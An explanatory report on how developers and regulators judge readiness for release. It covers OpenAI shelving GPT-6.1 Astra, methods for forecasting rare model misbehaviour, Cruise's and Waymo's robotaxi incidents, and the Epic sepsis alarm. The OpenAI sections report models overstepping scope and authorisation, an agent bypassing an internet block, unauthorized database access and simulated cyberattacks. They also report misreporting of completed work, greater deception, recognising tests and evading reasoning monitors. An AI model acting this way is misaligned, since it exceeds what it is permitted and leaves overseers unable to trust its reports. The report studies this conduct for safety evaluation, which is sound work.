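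A developer can also release some of a model's functions later than others. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to open the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. This keeps the riskiest functions away from most users even if everyone gets the rest of the model at once.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to that model, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan. Much of the public account comes from the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".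 Jain said it also fell slightly short in how it reported its work to users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) attributes nearly the same words to the company.

The details come from press summaries of the interview. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. Rai adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. None of these accounts gives the number of tests or a failure rate, so readers cannot tell how often the model behaved this way.

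Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a hard task. This improvement may help to explain the problem. Jain said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. When the PocketOS agent's credentials failed, it persisted in the wrong way, by finding another token instead of reporting the problem.

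OpenAI said it would investigate the regression and keep refining the model. It had also paused training and other work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed an internet block on 20 September. Mint reports that OpenAI said this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause and the shelved release were separate decisions. By November the company had resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg.

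On 17 November OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that OpenAI is investigating the cause. The article also describes Control Room, a new central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

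OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting to users, yet it later released GPT-6.2 Astra with a related fault that was worse than in GPT-6 Astra. The fault may have been milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have decided that the better results on scope outweighed it. Without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can check either explanation.

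### The Medicare incident

Meanwhile, the public had learned of a model overstepping outside a test. Rai notes that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system database. The incident involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It happened in June 2026 but became public only in September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

Unlike participants in trust experiments, people with Medicare records had not chosen to deal with an AI system and could not protect themselves by using OpenAI's products less. They had to rely on OpenAI's controls and on their government's ability to question the company. The hearing is not a measure of how much trust was lost, but it shows that the loss extended beyond OpenAI's customers to people who may never have used ChatGPT.

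The delay probably made matters worse. When a robot apologizes seconds after dropping a brick, the person has seen the whole mistake. A company that explains a mistake three months later also has to explain its silence, and people have reason to wonder what else has happened. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* mentions further disclosures by OpenAI about its systems' behaviour on US government websites.

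### Replaying real conversations

One way to foresee such behaviour is to give a new model the situations its predecessor faced. In June 2026 OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had begun to do this as part of its safety review. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and how well it worked.

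The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, after removing identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before. Another language model then measures how often each known kind occurs, and the researchers use that rate as the forecast for the new model. After release, they repeat the measurement on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

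They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tried to predict whether each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they got the direction right 84% of the time. They also compared replay with OpenAI's older tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. On the categories that both methods covered, replay was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, which is close to chance.

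Predicting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. GPT-5.4 was the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. For that release, replay was more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and was no better overall. It did better where behaviour really changed, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. This second comparison is more useful because developers mostly want to know about changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

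The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release, which should have fixed the forecast if the old conversations had been the problem. The largest errors remained, and they came mainly from differences between the test software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since corrected what they suspect was the main cause.

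Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that change. Connecting an untested model to the live services could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past responses, and read-only access to some services. Another model then compared real and simulated runs to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

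Companies that use AI agents face the same difficulty. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before launch. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But Nubank replaces any tool that could change a customer's data with a stand-in that returns a plausible response. The simulations can therefore show that an agent tried to block a card, but not what the bank's systems would have done next.

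Replay might well have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update, which was common and showed up in single replies, if the audit had treated it as misbehaviour. It would have been less useful for showing where a flattering conversation led, because every reply before the last comes from the older model and the user never responds to the new one. In its first account of the update, OpenAI blamed its own failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary work but found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

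### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Replay can only find behaviour that occurs in the sampled conversations. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. An ordinary test records only whether each prompt produced a bad answer. The proposed method instead measures p, the probability that a prompt produces a bad answer on any one try. A prompt with p of one in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single trial, but it is much more likely to fail than a prompt with p of one in a billion.

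At scale, much of the risk comes from the worst few prompts, so the question is how the highest p grows as people try more prompts. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers an answer. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

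s = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. They assume that the highest scores follow the type called Gumbel, whose upper tail has a simple form. If one prompt in n has a score above s, then for large n

ln(1/n) = a × s + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative. This is a straight line, so the researchers can fit it to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a larger n. Solving for p gives

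−ln p = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that follow from a and b. Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has a −ln p of 12 or less, and the worst in the whole test has a −ln p of 9. The factor for a tenfold increase is 9/12, or 0.75, and the developer can apply it again for larger numbers of prompts:

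| Number of prompts | −ln p of the worst prompt | Chance of a bad answer to that prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 | forecast |

With one answer per prompt, the test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures. By the 3/n rule, that would mean only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The forecast also indicates that 100,000 prompts probably include one that fails about once in 160 attempts, which is a serious weakness if a user finds it and keeps trying.

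Many small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If n prompts have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 attempts, this chance is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on several Claude models. In the main experiments, they asked for dangerous chemical or biological information and measured the probability of one specific harmful output. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed very badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the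 scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The new method underestimated the worst probability in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%. The researchers also tested whether Claude would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.14 on the questions a developer most needs to forecast, where no test prompt had made the misaligned action more likely than not.

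These results support rough warnings more than precise estimates. A forecast from the ten highest scores depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, while a popular service handles billions of requests. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so the worst prompt after launch may be of a kind the test did not include.

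### When the model recognizes a test

Both methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Williams and colleagues checked this assumption by looking for signs that GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They had a separate copy of the model judge whether each transcript came from a test, and used other monitors to search the model's reasoning for comments about being tested or overseen.

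| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges the transcript to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| The model states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones, so replay largely avoids the problem, at least for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, so realistic prompts may do less to hide a test from a more capable model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted by thezvi. In some tests, it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, which researchers use, among other tools, to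 detect such recognition.

Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized simulated cyberattacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye. The institute cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour. A model might attack targets more readily if it believes they are fake. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, because the model had been told to leave those targets alone.

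A model that behaves the same way in tests and in use can still surprise its developers if people start using it differently. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, and that it had not given this use enough attention in its tests. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made after launch, but it suggests that a forecast needs checking for as long as people use the model.

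### How the two decisions differed

In April 2025 OpenAI weighed good scores and a favourable user trial against a few testers' impressions. By September 2026 it had tested internally for the relevant faults and found them. The second decision was easier in that respect, because the safety team could point to specific behaviour. It also fits OpenAI's promise, made after the 2025 release, to let deception and unreliability block a launch. The company gave up a planned release just before its developer conference, so it was probably not acting for publicity alone.

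However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, with safeguards, even though it reported in the system card that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. OpenAI has not published a threshold that would explain why it released GPT-5.6 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's "bar" may be a reasonable judgement about severity and frequency, but outsiders cannot use it to predict what the company will do next time.

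OpenAI made both decisions, and no regulator or customer had a say in either. In 2025 the testers could raise doubts, but behavioural problems did not formally block a launch. The safety team's findings had more influence in 2026, though it is unclear from public accounts whether the team could have stopped the release by itself or had to persuade executives.

Outsiders could check the withdrawn model more easily than the shelved one. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the flattery in April 2025, and users' complaints helped end it. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can have used GPT-6.1 Astra. The recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, where the company announces its system cards, include one for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra. The public therefore has to take the company's word both that the model was unsafe and that its replacement is safer.

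Independent tests before release can produce different results from the developer's own. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, while the AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be true, because the institute ran only cybersecurity scenarios, without OpenAI's usual safeguards. But a buyer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have missed a serious weakness.

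Outside researchers could also replay public conversations instead of OpenAI's private ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to the WildChat collection in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, replaying the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than chance but a weak basis for a release decision. Outside researchers would also still need the developer to give them access to the new model before launch.

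## Robotaxis in San Francisco

A company that runs driverless taxis in California needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whereas OpenAI decided by itself whether to release its models. The DMV suspended the permit of Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, three weeks after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Cruise's rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, still operates in the city. Studies have found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but the DMV banned the cars from the state's freeways in November 2026.

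### The collision of 2 October 2023

In January 2024, Cruise published two investigations it had commissioned (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the collision.

At about 9:29 pm a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street side by side on a green light. A woman was walking across the road ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

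The Cruise software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But when planning the car's route, it considered only whether either of them would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other. The car therefore kept accelerating, from 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit the woman to 19.1 mph.

The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at that moment to avoid her, and concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not estimate by how much.

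| Seconds from impact | What the Cruise car did |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | Began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | Hit the woman at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Came to a stop |
| 1.83 | Started forward again, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | Detected a mismatch in wheel speeds and began an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less severe collision, such as this one appeared to be. To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used its tracking data from just before the collision. By then the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the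 car to pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stopped there. But its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car drove on at up to 7.7 mph.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that an automated vehicle makes when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Pulling over usually makes such a stop safer, because a car standing in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles and may be hit from behind. After this collision, however, pulling over was more harmful than staying in place. The manoeuvre suited a different kind of accident, and the software had no separate check that the road around and beneath the car was clear before it moved.

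Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed, so in a sense the car performed as designed. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The check that finally stopped the car measured only whether its wheels were turning at the same rate. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November and said its new software would have kept the car stationary.

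### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 am on 3 October, a Cruise director wrote to colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company's first meetings with officials that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff at those meetings played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging themselves. They assumed that officials would see it and ask. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

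The video did play properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials that afternoon. They noticed the second movement at once, had the video replayed several times and got truthful answers. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had not seen the full video before, and one described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". A regulator should not have had to depend on an internet connection to learn the most important fact about the collision.

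Senior managers had focused on correcting early news reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact. They were right that the Nissan had made the first impact, but the company kept giving journalists an incomplete account after it knew about the dragging. On 19 October it also sent the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, a written summary that mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging, with the full video attached.

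Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Its lawyers worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. They also could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen, so their finding about intent is not conclusive.

The collision and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging had partly separate consequences. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of the car's behaviour on 16 October, and Cruise responded with a software change in the recall. The DMV suspended Cruise on 24 October partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. In December the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information.

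The DMV let Cruise operate for three weeks after the collision. It might have objected more to Cruise's silence than to the accident, but it could equally have acted once it knew how badly the car had behaved, since it learned of the dragging late, from another agency. Quinn Emanuel attributes the suspension to Cruise's handling of its regulators, and Cruise's response supports this. Cruise changed the software in about a month, but it replaced much of its leadership to repair relations with regulators. Its chief executive resigned and it dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). It also laid off 24% of its staff.

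A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) objected to Cruise's talk of rebuilding trust because it implied that the company had once had it. Smart Cities Dive reported that San Franciscans had complained about stranded and erratic Cruise cars since 2022. The commentary also distinguished being trusted from being trustworthy and asked what Cruise had to do to earn trust. Cruise could not answer that with an apology, and outsiders had little technical evidence to consider because the company had redacted much of Exponent's analysis.

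General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). The suspension had halted Cruise's expansion and was probably one reason, but the cost of the business may have mattered as much.

### How companies judge that a robotaxi is ready

Anyone who claims that a robotaxi is ready has to state where and when it will drive. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. The domain may cover certain streets, speeds, times of day and kinds of weather, and a car that is ready for one domain may not be ready for another. Waymo kept its public service off freeways until November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will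 take to freeways*). A Waymo engineering director added that crashes on freeways are more severe and that construction work and police activity can differ from those on city streets.

Developers can set out the evidence for a domain in an argument called a safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case instead of prescribing a fixed set of tests. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) describes a way to build one. The main claim is that the vehicle can operate in its domain without unreasonable risk, and the developer supports this by showing that the vehicle meets agreed acceptance criteria. These include global criteria for overall statistics, such as injuries per million miles, and scenario-based criteria for particular situations, such as meeting a stopped school bus. The developer also has to argue that unforeseen situations will not raise the risk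 above the limit.

The acceptance criteria depend on what the developer compares the vehicle with. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists several options from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, as happened at Market Street. A developer might show that the vehicle reduces risk overall, that it is at least as safe as a comparable established system, or that reducing the risk further would not be practicable. These tests can give different results. For example, a fleet might prevent many crashes and still have a dangerous fault that its developer could reasonably fix.

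Waymo requires each new release to pass a readiness review. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company then monitors the cars in service to check whether they meet the measures on which it based its approval. Under guidelines it published in 2025 for approving software releases, Waymo also judges whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. This process can catch many faults, but Waymo both chooses the criteria and decides whether its cars meet them. Outsiders can judge the decision mainly by how the cars behave afterwards.

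### Faults that returned after a fix

Waymo's most persistent known fault concerns school buses. In September 2025 one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The Independent's *Waymo now under federal investigation after reports self-driving taxis don’t stop* (2025) reports that investigators thought similar cases had probably occurred, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

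CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses between the start of the school year and 1 December. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November, but the last of the 20 came after that date. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the bus in that case had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo refused, though it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

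A fallback can also fail when the car correctly stops and asks for help. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

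In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This suggests later changes helped, although the period includes the summer holidays.

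The pattern was similar on freeways. Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the service in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how, the next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

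On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and suspended its freeway service in other states too.

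CBS News also mentions that Waymo cars shut down in San Francisco during the December 2025 power cut. Stopping is sensible when a single car can't handle a situation, but a power cut affects many cars at once, and each one that stops in a lane obstructs other traffic, including ambulances. A developer that tests the safe stop one car at a time would miss this problem. Like the pull-over at Market Street, stopping is safe only under certain conditions, so the safety case needs separate evidence for it.

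The DMV took away Cruise's entire permit for driverless operation but barred Waymo only from the part of its domain where the fault had appeared. The difference may be due to the greater harm in the Cruise case, the DMV's belief that Cruise had withheld the facts, or both. A regulator can safely limit a ban to one type of road only if it trusts the company's account of what happened there.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

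When NHTSA widened the school-bus investigation, Waymo responded by citing its overall crash record. That record covers all of its driving, but the regulators were asking specifically about school buses. The record is still strong, and not all of the evidence for it comes from Waymo.

Waymo publishes regular comparisons with human drivers in the areas it serves, and its researchers have written a peer-reviewed study of 11 types of crash. The company also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes that comparison. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

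| Analysis by | Driverless miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Over 270 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Waymo, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer injuring pedestrians |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
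| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |

Waymo's data website shows a 95% confidence interval for each crash rate. The published totals are enough for a rough check of the main result. An 82% reduction amounted to 841 fewer injury crashes, so Waymo had about 185, and human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance. If crashes happen independently, chance alone could move Waymo's count by about 27 either way, which would put the reduction between about 79% and 85%. This range leaves out any error in the human benchmark, which is harder to measure because people don't report every minor crash.

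The IIHS figure is lower than Waymo's, but the two don't conflict, since the institute counted less serious crashes and used older data. The IIHS figure is probably the better guide for a sceptical reader, because Waymo had no part in choosing the method. The institute also found that Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers in one city, Austin.

Raw counts can give a very different impression. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by mid-November. But Waymo has by far the largest fleet, so it would account for most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found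 that its crash rate per million miles was falling.

A more serious limitation is that the averages count only crashes, and mostly describe mapped city streets. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, or blocks an ambulance, adds nothing to the crash rate. Encounters with stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes also make up a tiny part of the 270 million miles, so a car could handle them badly without much effect on its average. Waymo's claim that its cars prevent injuries overall can therefore be true even if, as the DMV says, they were unsafe near construction workers.

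### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to compare them. In the United States, human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far an autonomous fleet would have to drive to prove itself. If nobody dies in n miles, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/n deaths per mile at 95% confidence. To bring this bound down to the human rate,

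3/n = 1.09/100,000,000

n ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from Kalra and Paddock's study. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 12 years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went on sale, and that developers would need other kinds of evidence.

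Waymo has now driven about that far, mostly with paying passengers instead of in tests. Its analysis covered over 220 million miles through March 2026 and over 270 million through June. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July. But reaching this total does not by itself show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers do.

The calculation requires that nobody died in those miles, whoever was at fault, because the human rate also counts every death. Waymo's main figures combine fatal crashes with other serious ones, so readers cannot tell from them whether anyone died. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million.

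The human rate is also an average for all American roads, including fast rural highways where crashes are often fatal, while Waymo drives mainly in cities. If human drivers on the same streets had, say, 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo would need 500 million miles without a death to show that it matches them. Waymo's software has also changed many times, and miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about a new one. The injury comparison is much more reliable, because about 185 crashes are enough to estimate a rate.

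### Whether public trust follows the record

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. Its results measure trust among people who have mostly never used one.

| Survey | Afraid | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | about 75% | 19% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| 2018 | 73% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
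| 2025 | 61% | 13% |

Hawkins reported in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* that fear rose by ten points in 2018, after several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal. The timing suggests that people were reacting to the crashes. The Cruise collision does not fit this pattern, because the sharp rise from 55% to 68%, reported in CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, came before it, and the next survey after it found slightly less fear. The 2025 survey included just over 1,000 drivers, according to FI Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). With samples of that size, a two-point change is not meaningful, and a five-point change is only just large enough to take seriously.

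Incidents with other kinds of car may explain part of the rise in 2023. The same survey found that 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names such as Autopilot to drive without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. People who do not distinguish these systems from robotaxis may trust Waymo less after a Tesla crash, and would have little reason to trust it more when its own record improves.

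The safety record does not explain the figures well either. Fear fell between early and late 2017, before any robotaxi service had a meaningful record. It fell by only seven points from 2023 to 2025, while Waymo's mileage and the evidence on its safety were growing. Zena Assaad, an engineer who studies trust in autonomous systems, argues in a *Cosmos* magazine essay that statistical claims of fewer accidents are not enough to make people embrace driverless cars. The surveys are consistent with her view, although they do not show how many respondents had heard of the statistics.

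Personal experience may affect trust in robotaxis. CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025) reports an AAA spokesman's suggestion that people in cities with driverless cars may be more likely to trust them. In the same survey, 53% of drivers said they would not ride in one. Yet by late 2025 Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week in five metropolitan areas. Most people who fear robotaxis have never had to decide whether to ride in one, and people in some cities can evidently rely on them even when national trust is low.

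The 2025 survey took place before the school-bus and freeway incidents became public, so it cannot show whether they reversed the recent improvement. Baron reported that Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. The Cruise case partly supports her view, because concealment, whether or not Cruise intended it, did so much damage there. But openness alone is unlikely to be enough if the same fault keeps returning after the company announces a fix.

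## A hospital sepsis alarm that met new patients

A hospital alarm's errors are harder to see than a robotaxi stopped in the wrong place, because finding them requires comparing thousands of alerts with what later happened to the patients. Researchers have done this several times for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. In spring 2020 its alerts multiplied, although nobody had changed the model.

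### How the alarm works

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever, are common in other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model to help clinicians detect sepsis sooner. Every 15 minutes the model uses data from the patient's record, such as test results and medication, to calculate a score from 0 to 100.

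Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alerts in two emergency departments in Houston, which used Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The alert was a pop-up that interrupted doctors and nurses, but it appeared only when one of them opened the patient's chart, so staff were not notified of a high score until then.

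### The Michigan validation

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019.

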